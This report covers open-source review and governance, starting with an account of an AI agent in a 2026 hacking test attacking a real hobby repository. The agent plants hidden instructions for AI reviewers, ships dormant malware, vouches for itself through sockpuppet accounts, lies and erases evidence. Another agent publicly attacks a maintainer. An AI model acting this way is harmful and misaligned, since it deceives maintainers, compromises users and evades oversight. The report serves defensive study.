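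The institute has not named the project, and none of the published accounts describes it as a machine learning library. It seems to have been a small application that one person maintained with the help of AI coding tools. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the model's descriptions of a "tiny hobby repo" whose release files had two or three downloads each. Its maintainer invited contributions and tended to merge their own pull requests within about a minute.

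### The review as the maintainer met it

The agent first sent the maintainer a plausible bug report that mentioned parts of the program by name. In it, the agent asked the maintainer to run a script to reproduce the fault. The report also contained instructions for AI coding assistants, which a person reading the web page would not see. The agent had planned to submit a pull request if nobody responded.

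The pull request was titled "Fix crash by adding fallback". The contributor wrote, "I did a quick self-review and believe this is ready to merge" (institute's technical report, quoted in Willison, 2026). The fix worked, but the pull request also contained code that would fetch and run malware, designed to stay inactive during the project's automated checks.

The agent then emailed both developers privately under invented names and sent five file transfers. Two contained malicious code. In the other three, the agent urged the maintainer to merge the change and publish a release. The institute could not establish whether anyone opened the transfers.

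Then another GitHub user became suspicious of the instructions in the bug report, ran the code inside an isolated container and posted a public warning: "This PR should not be merged, it contains malware!" Running the code carried a small risk, since the agent briefly gained control inside the container, but it found no credentials there and did not get out.

The agent replied, "Nothing in my PR downloads or executes anything." A few minutes later a second account, which the agent also controlled, posted that it had reviewed the code and did not "see any download or malware in the diff". The first account thanked the second for its "independent verification". According to a summary of the model's reasoning, the agent chose the delay so that the comment would read "as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

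The agent also edited earlier posts and rewrote the history of its changes to remove the evidence. When people pointed to the malicious code, it called the code an honest mistake, pretended to have removed it and tried to add it again in another form. The institute found three successive versions of the code. The maintainer concluded that the pull request contained malware and closed it.

### Which signs of trust were false

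Maintainers can't investigate every stranger who sends a fix, so they look for signs that the change deserves trust, such as whether the code works. In this case the fix did work, and a maintainer who tried it would have seen the crash disappear. But a working fix doesn't show that the rest of the change is safe, and passing tests show even less if the hidden part stays inactive while they run.

The agent had very little reputation as a contributor because its account was less than two days old. GitHub had immediately suspended its first two accounts, and it created the third during a run that lasted 34.5 hours. But honest newcomers also have new accounts, and a small project that rejected them all would get few contributions. An agent with more time could submit harmless fixes for months and earn a real reputation before sending anything malicious. A rule requiring contributors to declare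 AI-written code would not have exposed this agent, because it posed as a human.

The malware's author gave the maintainer the first opinion and forged a second that repeated it. The maintainer therefore had no independent second review, which is valuable because someone who reads the code independently is less likely to miss the same fault.

Large projects have some protection against this. PyTorch's merge bot accepts approvals only from people on its list, so a stranger's comment can't get a change merged. A hobby project with one maintainer has no such list, and a stranger's comment may be the only second opinion the maintainer gets. The maintainer could ask an AI model to review the code instead, but in five of eight other runs that Anthropic examined, Mythos 5 expected an AI reviewer and tried to plant instructions to steer it, according to XenoSpectrum.

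The warning was better evidence than the endorsement because the maintainer could check it. The user had run the code and seen what it did, and anyone could repeat the test in a container. The second account had only reported seeing nothing. A single warning that can be checked should outweigh any number of assurances from strangers, and it should also outweigh a warning without evidence. If maintainers closed every pull request that somebody called malware, a hostile account could block an honest security fix with one comment.

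Changes to a safeguard's default are harder to check, because there may be nothing to run in a container. Suppose an agent proposed the imaginary change that turns off image screening, and its second account commented that the filter was slow and kept withholding harmless pictures. The comment would be believable, because many real users of Diffusers had complained of black rectangles. The maintainer would also be right to consider the number of complaints, but an agent can invent as many as it likes, and no test of the code would show that they were false.

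### What stopped it

The institute's summary credits a human maintainer with catching the code, while The Hacker News credits a person who read the change and publicly flagged it. In Gooding's more detailed account, the outside user started from the bug report, ran the code and warned the maintainer. By that account, the user found the malware, though the maintainer made the right decision. The maintainer may already have had doubts, but nothing published shows whether they would have found the malware alone.

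The institute judged that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The GitHub case supports this judgement, because the user who raised the alarm had no duty to look at the project. Without that warning, the maintainer would have had a working fix and a series of messages in favour of it.

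GitHub's barriers against fake accounts slowed the agent but did not keep it out. The institute's security team discovered the activity on 28 July, when it noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The team was using general security monitoring, which could not have blocked the pull request when the agent opened it.

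Merging the malicious code would have compromised anyone who worked on the project's code and anyone who installed the next release. That was probably a handful of people, since each release file had only two or three downloads. The merge would not have brought the agent closer to its goal, because nothing in the test network installed the software.

In other runs, agents took actions that didn't need a maintainer's approval. One published instructions and a working credential on GitHub, and agents in separate runs found them and took over the account. The first agent also ran code in at least 53 of GitHub's own containers, which automatically process projects' lists of required packages. Gooding reports that the institute found no sign that the code had escaped the containers.

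### Telling the model that the target was real

During the original run, the agent referred to the developers as "personas", as if the institute had invented them for the exercise. In August the institute could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and called the evidence mixed. On 23 October the institute published experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues that tested whether better information would have stopped the attack.

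An agent on a long task periodically condenses its record of the work into a summary, because the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 clarifications, including that the agent was on the live internet, that the developers were outside the exercise, and that an attack would affect real people. The model then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another AI model simulated the responses so that nothing it did reached anyone.

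Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, both without the clarifications and with all 16 in place. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. They also stopped the model at the same point and asked about the plan. Once about four clarifications were in place, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm real people. When they then let it continue the task, it still attacked.

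In a further test, the researchers added a section to the summary with "DO NOT ATTACK" in its heading. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent, but the instruction clearly had an effect that the facts did not. People who write instructions for agents can use this finding, but maintainers who receive the agents' submissions have no say in those instructions.

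The researchers also collected the model's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, and judged 15 kinds to be plainly invalid. Mythos 5 cited features that many real GitHub projects have: a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant (in 90 per cent of its answers), the maintainer's invitation to contribute (49 per cent) and low download counts (43 per cent).

All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Mythos 5 also gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded whatever conclusions helped the model complete tasks. They admit that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. They also acknowledge that a model's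 written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day and called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

### Results for newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model could attack an open-source maintainer or another outsider. They ran each challenge several times, recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope target, and examined its reasoning in the runs where it did not.

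| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
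| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the zero for Claude Opus 5.5, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when an attack looked difficult. A more capable model with the same tendency might have attacked. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs before reaching the limit on turns.

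Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models behaved better because they had recognised the test. Opus 5.5 also never attacked in the replay of the July incident, and the researchers think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness of a possible test.

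In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI reported that OpenAI's new model, by contrast, carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. However, in 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. It might behave better with a real maintainer, but the targets were outside its instructions whether or not they were real.

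### How far this applies outside the test

The institute stresses that it saw only a small number of events, under unusual conditions, and that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models with open internet access and no misuse filters had attacked real targets. The institute has since stopped allowing internet access by default in its hacking tests, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It also gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to the records for a separate review.

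The missing filters were less unusual for Mythos 5 than for most models. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers the model only by invitation, for defensive security work, and ships it without the filters that it uses in Fable 5, its generally available model. The institute maintains that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested.

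Whether a model can do this matters more to maintainers than whether it would do it unprompted, because a criminal with access to a capable model could ask it to. The July run is mixed evidence of that ability. The agent wrote a working fix and kept up two identities in public, but a suspicious user still exposed it. The agent ran only one campaign against one project, though, and somebody who ran the same campaign against a thousand small repositories would need only one where nobody opened a container.

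## How well reviewers catch harmful changes, and what AI-written contributions add

In the July 2026 incident, a stranger ran the code and then warned the maintainer about the malware. Most reviewers read a change without running it. Researchers have found that how often people notice a security flaw by reading depends heavily on whether they were asked to look for one.

### Experiments with planted flaws

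Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change online. Of these, 105 had at least three years' professional experience. The change was about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Participants knew the study was about code review, but not that it was about security.

Every participant reviewed code that failed to check user input. One version pasted the user's text straight into a database command, which allows SQL injection, and the other accepted a negative number that a user could exploit. The two flaws have the same cause and much the same remedy, but 52 of 80 reviewers (65 per cent) found the first and only 14 of 66 (21 per cent) found the second. SQL injection is a textbook example that many participants recognised, whereas finding the other flaw required reviewers to imagine what a dishonest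 user might type.

The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. In all, 60 of the 146 never found their flaw. Some had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability.

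In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of telling reviewers from the start to look for security problems. They gave 150 people 160 lines of Java that registered users on a website. When an error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. One group got no special instructions. The other three were told to focus on security, and two of them also got a checklist.

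| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues conclude that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of reviewers who noticed the use of MD5 roughly tripled. The share who noticed the logged password rose much more, but only one reviewer had found it without the instruction. This is still a very large effect for a sentence or two of instructions. The checklists made no significant difference, even though both contained items that pointed to the two flaws.

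Reviewers without the instruction often said they had been thinking about something else. One had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". Three thought finding the MD5 problem was not their job. The only person who found the logged password worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this mistake.

A project could easily copy the successful instruction into its pull request template. It would probably help less there than in the experiment, because people who see the same reminder on every pull request for a year will stop reading it. Even in the experiment, more than half of the reviewers who had just seen the reminder missed a password being written to a log file.

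### Flaws that escaped review in Chromium OS

Participants in both experiments reviewed unfamiliar code for a fictional project. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied real reviews in Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's laptop operating system, which requires review of every change. They searched 404,878 reviews for comments about security and confirmed 516 in which a reviewer had caught a defect. They also traced 239 defects that reviewers had missed back to 374 reviews that had approved the faulty code.

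The researchers collected the two groups in different ways, so comparing 516 with 374 does not give the project's detection rate. Comparing types of flaw is more informative.

| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Using a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Faults that depend on the timing of parallel tasks | 73 | 10 |
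| Failing to check input properly | 9 | 72 |
| Failing to control access properly | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |

Reviewers were good at catching flaws visible in a few lines, but bad at catching those that required understanding code elsewhere or noticing that a check was missing. The hardcoded `True` in vLLM's model files was easy to see, but it looked wrong only to someone who knew that administrators relied on a setting of the same name.

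Paul and colleagues also found that reviewers were less likely to catch a defect when the change touched many directories, and more likely to catch it when they took longer or had often reviewed that file before. If the change was a bug fix, the odds of catching a defect were about four and a half times higher. Reviewers who had done more reviews overall did worse, possibly because they were tired or in a hurry.

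The number of reviewers made no significant difference. This is a correlation in one project, and maintainers may call in extra reviewers for the hardest changes, which would hide a real benefit. But the result gives little support to the idea that a second approval is enough to make a change safe, and the second reviewer may, like the first, be thinking about readability.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can be told to focus only on security, and it can read the surrounding code without getting tired. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), who both work at Airbnb, tested three models on 40 of the company's past pull requests. Each pull request had introduced a flaw that outside researchers, hired testers or Airbnb's engineers later found. A model reviewed each pull request without any hint about the flaw, and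 a second model judged whether its comments would have prevented the problem.

GPT-5.5 did best, finding 57 per cent of the flaws, though with only 40 cases the true rate could be anywhere from 42 to 72 per cent. The researchers had used earlier failures to improve its instructions, and they worry that the instructions now suit these cases too well. In another test, the models had to search a whole repository for an existing flaw, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 69 per cent of 49 flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which would probably do better.

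These rates cannot be compared directly with the human ones, because the people in the experiments had about 150 lines to read, while the models had real changes to a company's code. The number of false alarms also matters, because a maintainer who gets ten unfounded warnings on every pull request will soon start ignoring warnings.

A contributor can also try to mislead an AI reviewer, as Mythos 5 did when it planted instructions for one. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises several studies of this problem, with conflicting results. Alexopoulos and colleagues wrote misleading pull request descriptions, refined them over repeated attempts and hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI reviewers. Thornton found that misleading comments in the code had no significant effect on the best models. In a third study, removing the comments before the review worked better than telling the model to distrust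 them. Projects can easily adopt this precaution, but it removes the reviewer's information about what the change is for.

### When the code is correct

All these studies count mistakes that almost any developer would admit to once someone pointed them out, such as writing passwords to a log. The hypothetical change from `screen_output=True` to `screen_output=False` is different because the code does what the contributor intends. A reviewer can easily see what it does, but two sensible maintainers could disagree about whether to merge it. Detection rates don't measure how such disagreements end. A maintainer wrote the pull request that added the opt-out to Diffusers (815), so the opt-out was not the result of a reviewer overlooking something.

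The finding about instructions probably does carry over. A reviewer thinking about speed will see a change that makes image generation faster. If the template asked who might be hurt by a new default, more reviewers would at least consider the question. None of these researchers tested such a prompt, and it may work less well than a reminder about security. Most developers who think about MD5 already know what is wrong with it, but many who think about harm know little about how people abuse image generators. In the 2021 experiment, the warning helped nearly half of those who had missed the familiar flaw to find it, but only 13 per cent of those who had missed a flaw that required them to imagine a user's bad behaviour.

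The results apply most directly to missing safeguards. When SDXL's pipeline was submitted without a filter, the reviewer's task was much like noticing a missing access check, which the Chromium OS reviewers usually failed to do.

An AI reviewer instructed to find vulnerabilities would probably let both changes through, because neither is a vulnerability in the usual sense. But a project could instruct it to flag every change that alters, bypasses or omits a safeguard, and have a person decide whether to accept the change. The AI reviewer wouldn't need to judge whether the filter should be on. Flagging such changes would also have been useful for vLLM, where the maintainers presumably did want the code to follow the setting.

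### How many AI-written changes arrive

Review quality depends on how much time maintainers have, and they now have more to review. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) reports a search of 10,000 popular GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. The search found 1,786 up to the end of July 2026, in 76 repositories. Transformers had the most, with 454, about a quarter of the total.

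Contributors opened 62 AI-written pull requests in January 2026 and 342 in May, and the monthly number stayed close to that level in June and July. A typical pull request changed 37 lines in two files. Maintainers rarely merged them and usually closed them within three days, mostly without giving a reason. Contributors disclosed their use of AI in only 14 per cent of cases, sometimes only after a maintainer asked.

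These figures count only pull requests whose label or title marks them as slop, so they miss bad ones that maintainers closed without labelling. Transformers' high count therefore reflects how diligently its maintainers label pull requests as well as how many poor contributions they receive. The low merge rate also follows almost by definition, since maintainers seldom merge changes they have marked this way.

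AI-assisted work in general is much more common and often acceptable. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports visible signs of AI use in 8.4 per cent of 23,237 pull requests from 48 repositories, many of them AI projects. The share was 69 per cent in the repository of ClickHouse, a database. The true shares are higher, because many people who use AI leave no visible sign of it.

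If each of the 454 pull requests took a Transformers maintainer ten minutes, which is a guess, together they took about two working weeks. A company can spare that time, but a volunteer with a full-time job may not be able to. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for security reports in February 2026. According to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026), reports had been arriving at about eight times the normal rate and none proved valid, compared with more than 15 per cent in the past.

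A tidy change that nobody discusses is a greater risk to safeguards than obvious rubbish, which is easy to refuse. In *The Quiet Contributions*, Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) collected 4,762 AI-written pull requests to popular Python repositories that had drawn no comments. Maintainers left no written reason for accepting or refusing them. If one of these changes had weakened a default, users would find no discussion explaining why.

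### The matplotlib dispute

Refusing a change can take up a maintainer's time and also cause them other trouble. Matplotlib is a Python charting library that machine learning researchers use heavily. On 9 February 2026, an AI agent using the account crabby-rathbun opened a pull request to matplotlib. The agent was running on OpenClaw, a platform for agents that act with little supervision. The maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the pull request two days later because matplotlib does not accept contributions from autonomous agents.

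The agent responded with a blog post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", accusing Shambaugh of insecurity and of protecting a personal fiefdom. The post then circulated on GitHub.

The same account sent a change to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, where contributors recognised the account and warned the project. SymPy had adopted a policy on AI only weeks earlier, but it assumed that a person was operating the tool. On the project's mailing list, somebody pointed out that with an agent "no human will be held accountable". Jassem Manita, who is listed first on the later paper *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, proposed an amendment to cover agents. SymPy closed the amendment in March without merging it, and the issue was still open in May.

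Neither change involved a safeguard, and Shambaugh had a written rule to cite. A maintainer who refuses to weaken an image filter can often cite only their own judgement that the change would do harm. That makes a personal attack easier to write and harder to answer. Merging the change would avoid such an attack, at least from the contributor.

One dispute is weak evidence that such attacks will become common. But an agent can write a hostile post about every refusal with almost no effort, and the maintainer named in the title has to deal with the consequences. Manita and Amari found no project policy that covers an agent attacking someone after a rejection. A project could reduce the pressure by issuing refusals from a group account or having a second maintainer publicly confirm them.

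### The rules projects have adopted

Manita and Amari compared the policies of six open-source organisations as of May 2026: matplotlib, SymPy, LLVM (a set of tools for building compilers) and three foundations that each support many projects. One of these foundations is the Linux Foundation, to which PyTorch belongs. They scored each policy from 0 to 5 on disclosure, responsibility, human oversight, licensing, enforcement and maintainers' workload, for a maximum total of 30.

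| Organisation | Must contributors disclose AI use? | Autonomous agents | Must contributors understand the change? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Yes, with a label | Banned | Yes, and answer questions about it | 20 |
| Matplotlib | In some cases | Banned, with possible report to GitHub | Yes, and explain why it is right | 18 |
| OpenInfra Foundation | Yes, with one of two labels | Not banned | Yes | 18 |
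| SymPy | Yes | Not covered | Yes, and defend it | 12 |
| Apache Software Foundation | Recommended | Not covered | No | 10 |
| Linux Foundation | No | Not covered | No | 7 |

The totals make the Apache and Linux foundations look worse than they are. Their guidance is mainly about copyright, on which both score 4 out of 5, and a foundation can let its projects decide how to conduct reviews. The two researchers also based the scores on their own judgement, and they say independent coders should repeat the scoring before anyone relies on it.

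Some of the ratings are generous too. Manita and Amari give LLVM full marks for oversight because they read its policy as requiring contributors to answer a reviewer's questions without going back to the AI. The passage they quote requires only that contributors "be able to answer questions about their work during review". A contributor could comply by pasting the question into a chatbot, and the reviewer might not find out.

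Even so, requiring contributors to explain their changes is probably the most useful of these rules for protecting safeguards. A contributor who wants screening off by default must give a reason, which the maintainer can then test. Disclosure is weaker because it depends on honesty, and most contributors whose work was labelled slop disclosed nothing.

None of the six policies limits how many pull requests an account may open or makes a contributor wait before sending another. LLVM forbids using AI on the easy tasks it sets aside for newcomers. A limit for new accounts would be simple to explain and would not require anyone to guess who had used AI, although someone could get around it by opening more accounts.

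The rules also have the same gap that Qiu and colleagues' survey found in the older ones. They cover who wrote a change, whether that person understands it and who owns the copyright. A person can follow all of them and still submit a harmful change, as long as they fully understand it, label it correctly and answer every question.

### Risk levels for parts of a repository

In July 2026 Gao and colleagues proposed rules that depend on which part of a repository a change affects. A project would keep a file, called an Agent Governance Manifest, that both people and AI agents could read. It would assign each area a risk level and list the evidence contributors must supply. In the researchers' example, documentation is low risk; tests and minor settings are medium; the main program logic is high; and login code, lists of required packages, build automation and security settings are critical.

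Before submitting a change, the contributor or their AI agent looks up its risk level and prepares a package of evidence that lists the affected files, the tests and their results, known limitations and anything missing. For riskier changes, the project can require a human contributor to confirm that they have inspected the change and take responsibility for it. The maintainer then checks the package and makes the decision.

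No project seems to have a complete system of this kind. When Gao and colleagues examined 50 GitHub repositories, 58 per cent had instructions for AI coding agents, mostly on how to build and test the software. Only 10 per cent classified contributions by risk in any way, and 4 per cent asked for particular evidence for AI-written or risky changes.

In a test of the idea, 15 people, each working with an AI assistant, reviewed five changes of different risk levels. They got the usual description, code and test results for every change, and also the evidence package for some. The reviews gave the change the same risk level as the project's own rules in 37 of 38 cases with the package and 15 of 37 without it. Participants rated the support they got at 6.1 out of 7 with the package and 3.3 without.

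This evidence is much weaker than it looks, because the package included a summary of the risk, while the other reviewers had no access to the project's risk levels and had to guess them. The test therefore mostly measured whether people could repeat a label they had been given, not whether they caught more defects or made better decisions. Still, the guesses showed that reviewers without the package often treated changes to build automation as ordinary technical edits. Ultralytics reintroduced the flaw in its automation with an edit of that kind.

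In a separate test, another 15 people prepared 45 packages with their agents' help. All 45 stated the risk level and review status correctly, and 41 met every formatting requirement. Contributors can therefore probably complete the required documentation, at least when researchers are observing them.

A contributor who wants fewer images blacked out by the Diffusers image filter might propose reducing to zero the 0.01 that the filter adds to its scores after a "special care" match. The example risk levels don't mention safety filters. The change would probably count as program logic and be rated high risk, but it could be rated medium if the number were in a settings file. Maintainers who want to protect the filter would have to name it in the manifest and mark it as critical.

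The manifest could then require the contributor to run the filter on two sets of test pictures, before and after the change. Say that the results, which are invented, are these:

| Test set | Blacked out before | Blacked out after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmless pictures | 40 | 25 |
| 1,000 sexual pictures | 900 | 870 |

Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many of the pictures people generate are harmless. On these figures it looks bad, because the filter misses 30 more sexual pictures and spares only 15 harmless ones. If 99 per cent of generated pictures are harmless, then 100,000 pictures include 99,000 harmless ones and 1,000 sexual ones. The change spares 1.5 per cent of the harmless pictures, or 1,485, and lets through 3 per cent more of the sexual ones, or 30. The maintainer has to decide whether sparing about 50 harmless pictures from being blacked out is worth showing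 one more sexual picture.

The answer depends on who sees that picture. It may not matter on a private computer, but it matters a great deal on a homework website. The risk level cannot resolve this question, but it requires the contributor to produce the numbers and prevents the change from going through as a minor adjustment. That would be better than what happened with the filter's opt-out, which appeared near the bottom of a list of release notes.

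A file-based manifest would also miss some changes. SDXL's pipeline was a new file that did not touch the filter, and vLLM's two faulty lines were in files for particular models. The project would also have to treat every new pipeline or model file as high risk until somebody has checked which safeguards it should use. Diffusers adds models so quickly that maintainers might be tempted to skip that check.

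### The upkeep of testing tools

Asking for evidence works only if contributors have tools to produce it. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 tools that test how well models handle altered or hostile input. Such a tool might change a few pixels in a picture to see whether an image classifier still recognises it. An image filter is also a classifier, so the same method could show how easily someone could get a picture past it.

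On 21 January 2026, five of the 28 projects were active, 22 were inactive and one was archived, meaning its owner had closed it to changes. Owotogbe and colleagues called a project inactive if nobody had changed its main code for 180 days. They estimate that half of such projects become inactive within about three years and five months of starting, and that 30 per cent are still active after five years.

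An inactive tool may still work, but these tools depend on libraries such as PyTorch that keep changing. For example, a tool that loads whole model objects and has not been updated since 2023 would fail with PyTorch 2.6's safer default unless the user turned the safeguard off. It would also lack any attacks researchers have invented since then.

A tool's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is maintained. CleverHans, which has the most GitHub stars of any tool in the study (more than 6,400), was inactive. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM gave to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, was active and had far more contributors than the other four active projects. Universities produced 22 of the 28 tools, and academics have little reason to maintain software after publishing the paper about it. Only three of the tools were made for large language models.

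For a change to a single filter, a library may be better off with a small test. The maintainers could keep a fixed set of harmless pictures and run the filter on them whenever a pull request changes it. Sexual pictures are harder to store in a public repository, but the project could store their embeddings instead, since the filter compares only embeddings. The test would run in seconds, but if a change to PyTorch broke it, somebody would have to repair it before the next merge.

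## What model licences and the law can require

A developer who runs Stable Diffusion in Diffusers works under two licences. The library's permissive licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, change and share the code for any purpose, as long as they pass on the licence and its notices. This licence therefore allows a developer to delete the image filter. The model's licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), gives people much the same freedom to copy and modify the weights but forbids certain uses, such as harassing a colleague.

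The two licences have nearly the same disclaimer. The suppliers provide everything "as is" and disclaim liability except where the law imposes it. But the disclaimer covers only their liability to "You", the person who accepted the licence. A woman whose face appears in a fake picture hasn't accepted the licence, so the disclaimer doesn't settle whether she can sue the suppliers.

### What an OpenRAIL licence forbids

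The model's licence belongs to the OpenRAIL family, short for Open Responsible AI Licenses. Its list of forbidden uses has 11 entries, including medical advice, predicting who will commit a crime, and anything illegal. One entry forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". That would cover a fake sexual picture of a colleague, although sexual pictures of adults are not themselves on the list.

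Anyone who shares the model, publishes a retrained version or offers it through a website must include the same restrictions in their own terms "as an enforceable provision". Beyond that, they can set their own terms, according to *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, an explanation of a sister licence. The restrictions should therefore apply to every retrained copy, but the duty to pass them on doesn't cover the source code that comes with the model.

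The licence also doesn't mention a filter. A developer who writes `safety_checker=None` has not broken the licence, even though Diffusers then prints a reminder to obey it. Somebody breaks the licence only by using the model for a forbidden purpose.

### The case for restricting use

Before Stable Diffusion existed, *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) argued for licences that restrict how a model may be used. Such a licence gave developers who worried about abuse an option between publishing a model without conditions and holding it back, as OpenAI at first did with its language model GPT-2. Companies had published many ethical guidelines that nobody could enforce, and legislation was slow.

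A licence can also address the faults of one particular model, which a legislature would never do. For a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States, Contractor and colleagues wrote a clause forbidding forecasts for anywhere else. They also forbade using an image-captioning program as an aid for blind people, because it always gives an answer even when it doesn't recognise the object.

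They expected much of the benefit to come without a lawsuit. Large organisations have lawyers who read a licence before anyone installs the software, and many will obey a restriction to avoid an expensive dispute. This is the most convincing part of the case, but it applies to organisations with lawyers, not to the anonymous makers of abusive pictures.

Contractor and colleagues acknowledged that this leaves the licensor to detect violations and be ready to sue. The wording also has to be precise. Most users can persuade themselves that they comply with the licence for JSON, a common data format, which requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil".

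### How many models have such a licence

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted the licences on Hugging Face. In September 2022, 209 model repositories had a licence from the RAIL family, about 1 per cent of those that stated a licence. By January 2024 there were 41,700, or 24 per cent. The family then ranked second by number of repositories, behind Apache at 38.1 per cent, and fourth by downloads.

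Image generators were the most common type of model with these licences, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion. Anyone who retrained Stable Diffusion had to keep its restrictions, so many of the 41,700 publishers probably inherited the terms without considering them. The figures are nearly three years old, and newer image models often come with terms their publishers wrote themselves.

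Libraries have mostly stayed with permissive licences. The standard definition of open source does not allow a licence to restrict any field of use, so a library with OpenRAIL terms would no longer qualify as open source. McDuff and colleagues note that a developer who depends on code under the GPL, the deepfake project's licence, may also be unable to choose an OpenRAIL licence.

### Whether anyone can enforce them

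A copyright licence permits something that copyright would otherwise prohibit. If a user goes beyond what the licence permits, the owner can sue for infringement. American courts have upheld open-source licences for ordinary software on that basis.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that copyright can enforce licence conditions on models. American copyright requires a human author, and an automated process produces the weights. Even if the weights had a human author, they would probably be too functional for copyright because they are closer to a procedure than to a book. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, users don't need permission, and breaking the licence conditions does not infringe copyright.

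The publisher could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who got the model from a third party may never have agreed. Some American courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying when copyright law allows it.

If Henderson and Lemley are right, the developer's library licence, which permits every use, is more secure than its model licence because people wrote the library's code.

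As far as Henderson and Lemley knew, no model publisher had sued over harmful use of its model by December 2024. They thought there were perfect test cases, because people were openly using image models to make sexual pictures without consent. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that offered this, but under California's law against unfair business practices rather than a model licence.

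Publishers have had more success enforcing their terms outside court. OpenAI banned a developer who had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, which was easy because the model ran on OpenAI's computers. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted leaked copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices. A takedown request works if the host cooperates, whether or not the licence would survive a trial.

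Cost is another obstacle. According to *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of the licence, a developer who pays for a lawsuit can recover only what the abuser has, and may get only a promise to stop.

Henderson and Lemley see some benefit in these terms being weak, because companies also use them to stop competitors from training on a model's output, and sometimes to frighten researchers. Midjourney, an image company, once told users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money, "we're going to come find You". It removed the line after complaints from researchers who were testing whether image models reproduced protected works. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses are harmful and ban them by statute.

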